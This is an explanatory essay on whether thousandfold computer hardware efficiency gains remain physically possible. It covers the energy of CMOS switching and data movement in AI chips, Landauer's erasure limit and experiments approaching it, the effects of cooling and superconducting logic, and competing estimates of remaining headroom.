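# Physical Limits on Computation and Whether Thousandfold Hardware Speedups Are Still Possible

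## What a hardware speedup is and where a chip's energy goes

Computer hardware calculates by switching electrical circuits on and off, and every switch turns a little electricity into heat. Physics sets a minimum on the heat that some operations release. Today's chips release far more than that minimum, which raises the question of whether hardware could still improve a thousandfold.

A thousandfold gain would be ordinary by past standards. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that the number of calculations per unit of energy doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024, so a thousandfold gain takes 27 years at the slower pace. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude, or three factors of ten.

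Known physics might allow another thousandfold speedup even if no company could build the machine, make it useful and sell it. Judging whether a speedup is physically possible or commercially practical requires a clear definition of what is supposed to improve.

### Bits and precision

A bit is a single 0 or 1. Chips store numbers as strings of bits, and a number's precision is how many bits it uses, so an FP16 number has 16 bits and an FP4 number has 4. "FP" stands for floating point, a binary version of scientific notation in which some bits hold the sign and leading digits and the others hold the exponent. One multiplication or addition of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

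Lower-precision numbers need much smaller multipliers. The number of logic gates (the small circuits that combine bits) in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of leading digits, so halving the digits cuts the multiplier to about a quarter of its size (Lemieux and Overton, 2026, *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*). Fewer digits also make the numbers coarser. NVIDIA's 4-bit format can represent only 16 distinct values, between −6 and 6, and compensates by attaching a scale factor to every block of 16 numbers. Neural networks tolerate this coarseness far better than scientific simulations do.

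Some speedups therefore come partly from less precise arithmetic. NVIDIA's 2017 Volta chip reached 125 trillion FLOP per second, about 80 times the rate of the GTX 580, the graphics card used to train AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. But the Volta figure is for 16-bit numbers and the GTX 580 figure is for 32-bit numbers. People training neural networks got the full speedup, but it was smaller for work that needed 32 bits.

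### Four meanings of speedup

A claimed speedup can refer to operations per second on one chip, operations per joule, operations per dollar, or latency, which is the time one user waits for an answer. Chip datasheets list operations per second first. Operations per joule is the same as "performance per watt", since a watt is one joule per second. Operations per dollar depends on the price of the chip and everything around it. Latency is the only one of the four that a person at a keyboard notices.

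These quantities can move in opposite directions on a single machine. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured inference, the running of an already trained model, for a small language model on one NVIDIA B300 chip as they varied the number of users. The model produces text one token (a short word or piece of a word) at a time. With one user, the chip produced a token every 2.15 milliseconds and used 994 millijoules per token. With sixteen users, total output rose from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, about five times as many, and energy per token fell to 347 millijoules, but each user waited 6.35 milliseconds per token, about three times as long. Energy per token multiplied by waiting time was almost the same in both cases, at 2.14 and 2.20 joule-milliseconds.

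The two authors work on a rival chip at the startup Exstill, and they ran the B300 with untuned software, so the absolute numbers may favor their argument. The trade-off is well established. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes the same tension between large batches and quick replies across every type of AI chip. Google has now split its product line because of this trade-off. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* reports that Google's eighth-generation chips have separate designs for training and fast inference, the first such division since 2015.

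Including price complicates the comparison further. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported that Google's seventh-generation chip delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 on one open model at FP8. The size of a gain can also depend heavily on the measure used. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind that comparison, also tested NVIDIA's newer Rubin system against its predecessor. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that Rubin earned 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best older setup, and that at a demanding 170 tokens per second it delivered up to 67 times the throughput per dollar of total cost. The larger ratio probably reflects the older machine's inefficiency at that speed as much as Rubin's improvement.

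### Why energy ties them together

One identity connects speed to efficiency:

operations per second = power × operations per joule

The number of operations a machine performs per second equals the number it performs per joule times its power in watts, or joules per second. This is true of a phone, a chip or a whole data center, so a machine with a fixed power supply can get faster only by doing more operations per joule.

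By NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which together perform 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second at FP8, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Reaching a thousand times that speed with the same kind of chip would take 100 gigawatts, roughly the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors. Chips a thousand times more efficient would reach it on the original 100 megawatts. NVIDIA has started to present its hardware in terms of performance for a fixed amount of power. At the Hot Chips 2026 conference, it rated Rubin by the 100-megawatt site instead of by the chip (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

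When a chip serves one user, the time per token is the energy per token divided by the power. The B300 drew 461 watts in this case and used 994 millijoules per token, which gives 2.15 milliseconds, matching the measured time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that the arithmetic for each token accounts for only about 0.89 of those millijoules. A chip that drew the same power and spent all of it on arithmetic would finish a token in 1.9 microseconds.

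A thousand chips do a thousand times as much total work per second as one chip, but they don't produce one reader's answer a thousand times sooner, because a language model must generate each token before it can start on the next.

Operations per joule are less closely tied to cost. A Rubin chip's share of that 100-megawatt site is 2.5 kilowatts, which costs about $2,200 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while AI chips of this class sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A thousandfold gain in operations per joule would eliminate nearly all of the electricity cost per operation, but it would not change the purchase price per operation unless each chip also did more work.

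### The energy of one switch

Almost all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. A CMOS logic gate has two sets of transistors, which act as switches. One set can connect the gate's output to the supply voltage V, and the other can connect it to ground. The output leads to a wire and the inputs of other gates, which together act as a capacitor with capacitance C. The gate writes a 1 by charging this capacitor to V and a 0 by draining the charge to ground.

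Filling it takes a charge of CV, and the supply delivers all of that charge at the full voltage, so it gives up an energy of CV². The capacitance ends up holding only half as much, CV²/2, because its own voltage climbs from zero to V as it fills. The other half becomes heat in the transistor. When the output later drops to 0, the stored half turns into heat as well. Each transition therefore costs

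E = CV²/2

and a full cycle up and down costs CV². The resistance of the switch does not appear: a poorer switch takes longer and wastes the same amount. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on low-energy circuit design, calls this waste structural rather than unavoidable, because the loss comes from applying the full voltage all at once. Raising the voltage slowly shrinks it, an idea that reversible computing builds on.

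In round numbers from Ho and colleagues, wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, so a one-millimeter wire has 0.2 picofarads, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads. At a supply of 0.65 volts, each transition uses ½ × 2 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.65², or 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is 42 femtojoules (a femtojoule, fJ, is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Halving the voltage would cut this energy to a quarter.

The natural unit for energies this small is kT, Boltzmann's constant times temperature, which is the scale of random thermal energy at that temperature. At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The millimeter of wire uses about ten million kT per transition, while the minimum heat for erasing a bit, the Landauer limit, is slightly less than one kT.

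### Where the energy goes

Chips also lose energy without switching, because transistors leak a little current even when off. Ho and colleagues calculate that the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100 could leak about 520 watts if each leaked at a typical rate, which would be close to the chip's whole power rating. Measurements have found much less leakage (under 2% of a processor's energy in one 2014 study), and most of the energy goes into switching.

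The table below lists how much energy some common operations use. The second column gives the estimates that Ho and colleagues collected, and the third converts them to kT. The last column gives newer figures. The gate figure is an estimate from *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (2026), and the others are for NVIDIA's A100, a 2020 chip, and come from *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026). An attojoule (aJ) is 10⁻¹⁸ joules and a picojoule (pJ) is 10⁻¹².

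| Operation | 2023 estimate | In kT | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 100 aJ to 100 fJ | 2 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10⁷ | about 60 aJ per transistor |
| One FP16 operation | about 150 fJ | 4 × 10⁷ | 700 fJ |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 600 fJ | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 4.7 pJ, as a read from shared on-chip memory |
| Reading a bit from external memory | about 5 pJ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 13.1 pJ |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1 to 10 pJ | 2 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10⁹ | 8 pJ |

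The CV²/2 formula reproduces some of these entries. A wire 1.4 centimeters long, about half the width of a large chip, uses 590 femtojoules per transition, almost exactly the 600 femtojoules listed for moving a bit across the chip. By the same formula, a 100-attojoule gate has the same capacitance as 2.4 micrometers of wire, so the wires between small gates can easily use more energy than the gates.

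Several of the newer figures are two to eight times higher than the older ones, mainly because they cover more of the chip. For the arithmetic circuit alone, Lemieux and Overton list 110 femtojoules for a 16-bit addition and 210 for a multiplication at the 7-nanometer generation, an average close to the 150 in the table. The 700 femtojoules come from tests on a working A100, where storage and control circuits around the multiplier presumably add to the total. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 520 femtojoules for the newer H100. The A100 and H100 figures are both based on measurements by Antepara and colleagues, so they are not independent.

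The difference is easier to trace for external memory. The A100 uses 13.1 picojoules per bit, of which 4.6 are used in the memory chips and 8.5 in moving the data across the processor. On either set of figures, fetching one 16-bit number from external memory takes 300 to 500 times as much energy as an operation on it, which is why moving data often uses more energy than arithmetic. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the memory of NVIDIA's H200 drawing up to 248 of the chip's 700 watts under a deliberately heavy load.

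Adding up unit energies like these gives a good estimate of total energy use. Karfakis and colleagues counted the operations and bytes in AI workloads on the A100, multiplied each count by its unit energy, and added the energy from idle power. Their estimates differed from the measured totals by 3.0% to 6.8% on average.

### A current chip as baseline

NVIDIA's Rubin is among the most powerful AI chips now in production. Its datasheet lists its peak speed at each precision, and the notes to one chart give an assumed power of 1,800 watts per chip. Dividing speed by power gives the chip's efficiency at each precision.

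| Precision | Peak FLOP per second | FLOP per joule at 1,800 W | Energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 450 fJ |
| FP8 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9.7 × 10¹² | 103 fJ |
| FP4 | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 51 fJ |

The baseline for current hardware is the FP8 figure, rounded to 10¹³ FLOP per joule, or about 25 million kT per operation. Headroom is the factor by which a stated limit exceeds this baseline. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at FP4, but that figure assumes the chip skips near-zero values, so it does not belong in a comparison of arithmetic.

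The baseline efficiency is somewhat high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the chip's final rating at 2,300 watts, which lowers its FP8 efficiency to 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, close to the 7 × 10¹² for the whole 100-megawatt site. The energy used by arithmetic circuits also suggests that the baseline is high. Manohararajah and Thangarasa laid out an FP8 circuit for a 5-nanometer-class process, simulated it gate by gate, and got 246 femtojoules for a multiplication plus an addition, or 123 per FLOP. That is more than the 103 femtojoules per FLOP that the entire Rubin chip would use at 1,800 watts, though Rubin's newer manufacturing process can explain some of the difference.

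It is also a peak figure, which a chip reaches only when every multiplier is busy and its data is already at hand. While serving a small language model, the B300 used between 391 and 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic alone required. Tuned software would roughly halve that gap, by the same paper's estimate, and larger models keep the multipliers busier.

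## The minimum energy needed to erase a bit

Better circuits and lower voltages can shrink every energy in the tables above, but they cannot bring the heat of erasing a bit down to zero. Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, gives the minimum. Resetting a random bit to a fixed value, in surroundings at absolute temperature T, releases on average at least

Q = kT ln 2

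of heat, where ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule would cover about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, enough to wipe 44 exabytes. "Random" means that the bit is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. The limit applies to the average because heat fluctuates at this scale, and a single lucky erasure can release less.

### Deriving the limit from entropy

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys with a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1, and a reset must leave the particle on the right. Someone who knows the particle is on the left can push it over the hill and recover all the energy spent on the climb by braking it on the way down. A computer's circuits, however, apply the same push whatever the data are.

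Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest in the right valley regardless of which valley it started in. Frictionless mechanics works equally well backwards. In reverse, the same force would sometimes have to move a particle at rest on the right to the left valley and sometimes leave it where it was, but the laws of mechanics allow only one outcome from one starting point. Friction removes this conflict but produces heat.

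The amount of heat follows from entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W.

1. Suppose each valley offers the particle W arrangements. A random bit could be in any of 2W, so its entropy is k ln 2W.
2. After the reset, the particle is certainly on the right, and the entropy is k ln W.
3. The bit's entropy has therefore fallen by k ln 2.
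4. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the bit and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings gain at least k ln 2.
5. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q is at least kT ln 2.

Landauer pointed out that this reasoning doesn't guarantee that any device can reach the minimum. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011), Charles Bennett qualifies step 5 by noting that entropy can also leave by disordering something else in the environment. A chip has no large stock of order to use up this way, so in practice its entropy leaves as heat.

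### Which operations the limit covers

An operation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always determines its input.

The minimum heat depends on how much information the operation discards. Two random inputs hold two bits of information. The output of an AND gate is 0 three-quarters of the time, so it carries only 0.81 bits. If nothing but the output survives, the operation discards 1.19 bits and releases at least 1.19 × kT ln 2, or 0.82 kT. (Landauer worked through an equivalent three-bit example and printed 1.18 kT, but that figure is the loss in bits, before multiplying by ln 2.)

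| Operation on random inputs | Information lost | Minimum heat | At 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | none | 0 | 0 |
| Reset one bit | 1 bit | 0.69 kT | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| XOR (are the inputs different?), keeping only the output | 1 bit | 0.69 kT | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| AND, keeping only the output | 1.19 bits | 0.82 kT | 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| AND, keeping both inputs and writing to a blank bit | none | 0 | 0 |

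Copying a bit onto a blank one also loses nothing, because subtracting the original from the copy restores the blank. Reversible computing uses such operations to avoid the limit. But a program can lose information without explicitly erasing a bit. When two branches rejoin, the machine's state no longer shows which one it took, and Bennett counts this as an erasure.

Logical irreversibility is a property of the rule that links inputs to outputs, while physical irreversibility means that the process carrying out the rule creates new entropy. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) stresses that either can occur without the other. A NOT gate on a chip is logically reversible but still turns at least 20,000 kT into heat when it switches. A very slow reset of a random bit is logically irreversible but creates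 no entropy, because it only moves entropy from the bit to the surroundings, much as a piston does when it slowly compresses a gas at constant temperature. Running the reset backwards would draw kT ln 2 of heat back in and leave a random bit, but it would not recover the lost data.

### Does the argument assume what it proves?

The derivation relies on the second law, and some critics think this makes it circular. The objection comes from the debate over Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses information about single molecules to turn heat into work. In one version, the demon slides a partition into a box that holds one molecule, notes which side the molecule is on, and lets it push the partition like a piston. This yields kT ln 2 of work, seemingly in violation of the second law. Bennett (1982) argued that the demon must erase its one-bit record before starting again, and that the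 erasure uses up the work it gained.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle doesn't explain why the demon fails. If the demon obeys the second law, it must fail anyway, and if it doesn't, a principle that rests on the second law can't stop it. Bennett accepts that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defends it as an explanation of which step requires the energy. His concession matters little for computer hardware, since it means that erasing random bits with less than kT ln 2 of energy each would violate the second law.

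Researchers still disagree about whether measuring a bit or erasing it must dissipate energy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the dissipation to the demon's measurement. Either way, a full cycle of measuring and erasing would have to dissipate at least kT ln 2. The answer would matter for a machine that copies bits without ever erasing them, because copying resembles measurement. If measurement had to dissipate energy, such a machine could not avoid doing so. Bennett argues that it need not, using explicit models of mechanisms that measure or copy reversibly.

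Another philosopher, Orly Shenker, described a gear that returns a memory element to neutral from either of two positions with the same turn, apparently without using energy. Bennett answers that the gear must at some point stop holding the two positions apart. The element then has twice as much room to move in, like a gas that leaks into an empty chamber without doing work. Its entropy rises by k ln 2, and the rest of the turn has to squeeze it back into the smaller space.

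### Biased, correlated and known data

Real data are rarely random, which lowers the minimum. A bit that is 1 nine times out of ten carries 0.47 bits of information, so erasing it requires at least 0.33 kT. Landauer noticed this and added the condition that the reset must be tailored to the data. For example, doing nothing resets a bit to 1 if it is always 1, but not if it is always 0.

Stochastic thermodynamics, a theory of small systems that change quickly and far from equilibrium, makes the condition exact. Its basic equation, for a system in contact with surroundings at one temperature, is

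σ = ΔS + Q/kT

Here ΔS is the change in the system's entropy in units of k, Q is the heat released, and σ is the total entropy created, which is never negative. Landauer's principle is the case where ΔS is −ln 2. Any heat above the minimum increases σ.

Suppose a circuit erases evenly random bits with σ equal to zero. If it receives the nine-in-ten bits instead, the theory predicts that σ rises by 0.37, the "mismatch cost". The heat is then 0.33 + 0.37, or about 0.69 kT, the same as for random bits. For a bit whose value is certain, the minimum is zero and the mismatch cost is ln 2, so the heat is again 0.69 kT. A general-purpose reset therefore releases no less heat when the data are predictable.

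This also answers the objection that a deterministic computer's starting state fixes every later value, so it never handles random bits. A reset that can merge two states releases the heat even if one of them never occurs.

Correlated bits work the same way. Two copies of one random bit hold one bit of information between them, so the minimum energy for erasing both is kT ln 2. Erasing each copy without using the other would release at least twice that as heat. A circuit could reach the minimum by using one copy to clear the other reversibly and then erasing the remaining copy.

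Wolpert and colleagues nevertheless call the limit "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers." The limit assumes complete freedom to choose the physical process, but a real computer must finish in a fixed time and repeat the same process at every clock tick. Each constraint adds to σ, which accounts for nearly all of a chip's heat. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, by contrast decode genetic instructions at an energy cost within a factor of ten of the limit. The criticism is fair when the goal is to predict a chip's power use, but the minimum still holds.

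### Experiments near the limit

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues carried out Landauer's thought experiment almost literally. They used a focused laser to hold a glass bead 2 micrometers across in water, where it could rest in either of two places about a micrometer apart. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the two, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. The average heat released fell toward kT ln 2 as they slowed the cycle. Two years later, Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer repeated the test more precisely with a particle 200 nanometers across, using electric forces that a computer adjusted as it tracked the particle.

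Later tests used hardware closer to real memory. In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) erased bits stored in magnets less than 100 nanometers across. Each magnet stores a bit in the direction of its magnetization, as a hard disk does. The energy they measured agreed with kT ln 2 to within two standard deviations. TU Delft's *Challenging the physical limits of a computation* describes an experiment in which the quantum spin of a single magnetic molecule held the bit. Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues also reached the limit, and stayed close to it at higher speed because the spin responds very quickly. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of erasure with superconducting flux logic* (Saira, Matheny and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment on erasure in superconducting circuits.

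The most recent result uses a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when cold enough. Magnetic fields can pass through a superconducting film as tiny whirlpools of current called vortices, which tend to stick at particular spots. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used the position of one vortex as a bit. They cooled a niobium film 55 nanometers thick to 4.2 kelvin (−269 °C), found places where a vortex could settle in either of two spots a few nanometers apart, and pushed it back and forth with an alternating current. Because the heat was too small for a thermometer to detect, they tracked the vortex with a magnetic microscope that can resolve movements of about 0.3 nanometers and calculated the work from how far the motion lagged behind the force.

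JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* quotes Yonathan Anahory, who led the study with Nofar Fridman, as saying the bit can run at "approximately five times Landauer's limit." That number comes from a simulation. In the experiment, the work measured over a full cycle with a strong drive was as low as four times the limit. Slow drives gave values below the limit, but the vortex then had time to jump between the spots on its own, so it could not have stored a bit. With a fast drive, a full cycle takes four times as much work as an erasure, because the vortex crosses the barrier twice and always starts on the side it has to leave, whereas a random bit is already in the right place half the time. The measurement doesn't convert directly into an erasure energy, however, because the work at this pair of spots rose about tenfold between 0.3 and 100 kilohertz.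 Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated a true erasure with the same parameters and got about five times the limit at 150 kilohertz. They expect about ten times at 250 megahertz, the fastest rate at which the vortex could move between the spots.

The simulated bit would also keep its value for only about a seventh of a millisecond, because heat alone made the vortex jump between this pair of spots about 7,000 times a second. Other pairs would have held the value for days or far longer, but moving the vortex between those spots took more work.

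### The cost of erasing quickly

A bit that has to move through something like friction costs more to erase when the erasure is fast. The friction force is proportional to speed. Moving the particle a distance d in time t therefore takes a force proportional to d/t, and work proportional to d²/t. Dividing by kT turns the friction coefficient into the diffusion constant D, which measures how fast the particle wanders on its own. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the best possible case, in which the experimenter can shape the valleys at will:

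ln 2 + V/(2Dt) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2V/(Dt)

W is the minimum average work, and V is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure, roughly the square of half the distance between the valleys. For very fast erasures, W approaches the lower bound because the particle only needs to reach the edge of the correct valley, about half the usual distance. For slow erasures between deep valleys, the upper bound is the better estimate.

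A bead the size of Bérut's diffuses through water at about 0.2 square micrometers per second, so V/D is a little over one second. Proesmans and colleagues calculate that the extra work in Bérut's experiment was 10.2 kT × V/(Dt), and that an optimal protocol would lower the coefficient to 1.8. To come within 10% of the limit, the experiment would need nearly three minutes per erasure, and the optimal protocol would need about half a minute. An electron moving 20 nanometers through a silicon transistor diffuses about two billion times faster than the bead and has a fiftieth of the distance to cover. By the same formula, an optimal one-nanosecond erasure would add less than a thousandth of kT. Speed alone therefore explains very little of the gap between today's chips and the limit.

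For a bit made of two energy levels, the constant depends instead on how quickly the bit exchanges heat with its surroundings. *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) gives the extra heat as kT × π²/(4Γt) when the exchange is weak, where Γ is its rate. Stronger contact reduces this heat, but only to about 2.6ħ/t, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At room temperature, this minimum adds less than a ten-thousandth of kT to a one-nanosecond erasure. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet derived the result for one model, a single electron state coupled to a reservoir, and suggest that its form holds more widely.

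The 1/t rule has exceptions. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (Basile and Proesmans, 2024) simulated the six-transistor memory cell used inside processors and used machine learning to find the most efficient way to erase it. Faster erasure released less heat because the cell leaks current constantly and had less time to do so. In the fastest cases, the total heat settled near 5 kT. The general bound still holds because its extra term depends on the number of electron jumps during the erasure as well as on the time. A higher control voltage makes the electrons jump more often, and about 0.07 volts more is enough for each tenfold increase in speed.

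The simulated cell is idealized and lacks the manufacturing variations of real transistors. It reaches its lowest energies only at supply voltages so low that it soon loses its data. Still, the result removes one reason to expect a hard trade-off between speed and heat in ordinary memory.

### Does cooling evade the limit?

The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can release less heat per erasure. At 4.2 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, 71 times less than at 300 kelvin. But a refrigerator then has to pump that heat out to the warm room. By the second law, moving heat Q from a cold temperature T꜀ to a warm temperature Tₕ takes work of at least

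W = Q (Tₕ − T꜀)/T꜀

If Q is kT꜀ ln 2, a perfect refrigerator needs k(Tₕ − T꜀) ln 2 of work to remove it. Adding the original heat gives a total of kTₕ ln 2, which is the limit at the warm temperature, so cooling saves no energy.

Real refrigerators are much less efficient. The large helium plants that cool particle accelerators draw roughly 250 watts for each watt of heat they remove near 4 kelvin, and small laboratory coolers draw several thousand. The table applies these figures to a vortex bit at five times the cold limit.

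| What the figure includes | Energy per erasure | Multiple of the 300 K limit |
|---|---|---|
| The bit alone | 2.0 × 10⁻²² J | 0.07 |
| With a perfect refrigerator | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 5 |
| With a large helium plant (250 W per W) | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 18 |
| With a small cooler (5,000 W per W) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 350 |

Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. On these figures, cooling would reduce this to about 4,000-fold with the large plant and 200-fold with the small cooler, before counting the circuits that read and control the bit.

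Cooling also does not reduce the quantum part of the extra heat from erasing a bit in a finite time t, because that part, 2.6ħ/t, does not depend on temperature. Van Vu and Saito (2023), in *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport*, prove a related bound in which a fast erasure releases heat even as the temperature approaches zero. At 4.2 kelvin, the quantum term for a 10-picosecond erasure would add about two-thirds to kT ln 2, and the refrigerator would multiply that heat as well.

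Cooling can still save energy if it allows a device that saves more than the refrigerator uses. Superconducting logic is the main candidate. Johnson (2026), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, lists about 10⁻²¹ joules per operation for its most efficient form, clock rates above 100 gigahertz for its fastest, and 10⁻¹⁹ joules to transmit a bit. That energy per operation is about 25 times the cold limit. With the refrigerator included, an operation would use between 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 20 to 400 times less than a 100-attojoule CMOS gate. The savings on wiring could be larger, because sending a bit across a conventional chip takes 600 femtojoules, more than a thousand times the superconducting figure even with the small cooler's energy included.

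Some superconducting circuits are less efficient. *Attojoule superconducting thermal logic and memories* (Wang, 2025) demonstrates gates that use a few femtojoules each. Including the energy needed for cooling to near 4 kelvin, they would consume more than most conventional gates.

Memory is the weakest part of the technology. Established superconducting memory cells take up around 100 square micrometers per bit, thousands of times the area of a memory cell in a modern processor. The vortex bit is attractive mainly because its cells are smaller, and other designs are also in development. Infobae's *El MIT desarrolla un dispositivo superconductor que promete acelerar a las computadoras* (2026) describes an MIT device with an ultrathin superconducting film between two magnetic layers. Current flows freely when the layers' magnetizations point in opposite directions and encounters resistance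 when they point the same way, and the device keeps its state without power. The MIT team has switched one device without disturbing its neighbor, which any larger memory would require.

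## How much improvement the erasure limit leaves in principle

The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for each bit erased, while a chip's efficiency is measured in operations per unit of energy. Comparing the two requires knowing how many bits an operation has to erase, and estimates range from about ten to several thousand. Depending on the estimate, a thousandfold gain would use up a small part of the remaining room for improvement or nearly all of it.

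### Forethought's estimate

The simplest calculation comes from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the group calls a rough research note, gets its answer in five steps:

1. By Landauer's principle, a joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, for a total of about 10.
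3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
4. Current chips reach about 10¹³ FLOP per joule.
5. The ratio is 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

On this estimate, a thousandfold gain would still leave room for a further 3,000-fold gain. Forethought expects only about two of the 6.5 orders of magnitude to come from the current kind of chip, a figure it takes from the CMOS estimate by Ho and colleagues.

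The number of erasures per joule is sound. At 75 °C, the limit for a chip is 3.0 × 10²⁰, slightly less than at room temperature. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026), the number applies only if the machine reuses its memory, returns it to a standard state, and holds each bit with a stated reliability. A machine supplied with blank memory could fill it while releasing almost no heat, but blanking that memory beforehand would have used energy outside the machine.

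The figure for current chips matches Rubin's peak FP8 efficiency, so a chip doing real work is further from the limit than 6.5 orders.

### Why another count leaves only three orders

According to a competing argument, only about three orders of magnitude of improvement remain, because switching a transistor already takes roughly 1,000 times the Landauer limit. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) puts the minimum gate energy of recent chips at about 5 attojoules, which is about 1,700 times the limit, or 3.2 orders of magnitude.

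Both numbers can be right, because Forethought counts operations and the competing argument counts switches. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, an operation uses 100 femtojoules, which would pay for 20,000 switches at 5 attojoules each. The headroom per operation is therefore a product of two factors:

3.5 million = 1,700 (energy per switch ÷ limit) × 2,000 (20,000 switches ÷ 10 erasures)

Perfect switches in an otherwise unchanged chip would gain the factor of 1,700. The factor of 2,000 would require redesigning the chip so that an operation needs only ten switches instead of the equivalent of 20,000.

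The 20,000 figure is an energy equivalent, since part of the 100 femtojoules goes into wires and memory. A direct count gives a similar number. Ho and colleagues multiply the H100's 80 billion transistors by its 1.83-gigahertz clock rate, divide by its FP16 speed, and get 148,000 transistors per operation. If about 10% of them switch in each clock cycle, as is typical, an operation takes about 15,000 switches.

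The same count shows that three orders of magnitude is a low estimate even for switches. An H100 with a tenth of its transistors active performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second while drawing 700 watts, or 48 attojoules per switch. That is 17,000 times the erasure limit and ten times the figure for a bare transistor. A gate in a real circuit must also charge its wires and the inputs of the gates that follow it, and Frank and Edwards estimate that this load multiplies a transistor's energy by 30 to 40.

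### How many bits an operation erases

The estimate of ten erasures assumes the chip discards both inputs and keeps only the result. But a chip running a neural network usually keeps one input, the stored weight, for the next calculation. Multiplying by a known nonzero number loses no information if the machine keeps the full product, because division recovers the other input. A machine built to avoid erasure could therefore manage with fewer than ten.

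Ordinary circuits erase far more because they throw away intermediate results. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has 16 AND gates, which produce the partial products, and 12 adders that combine them. Every gate overwrites its last output in each new calculation. In a report for Open Philanthropy on the brain's computing power, Joseph Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient existing designs erase 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 128 bits at n = 4 and 512 at n = 8. He also cites a count of 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit multiplier and treats each transistor that switches as about one erasure.

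An FP8 number has fewer significant digits than an 8-bit whole number, so 512 is probably too high for FP8. But the count leaves out the circuits that fetch the numbers and control the multiplier. For 4-bit operations, Ho and colleagues use a range of 30 to 3,000 switches, and the upper end includes a tenfold allowance for such overhead.

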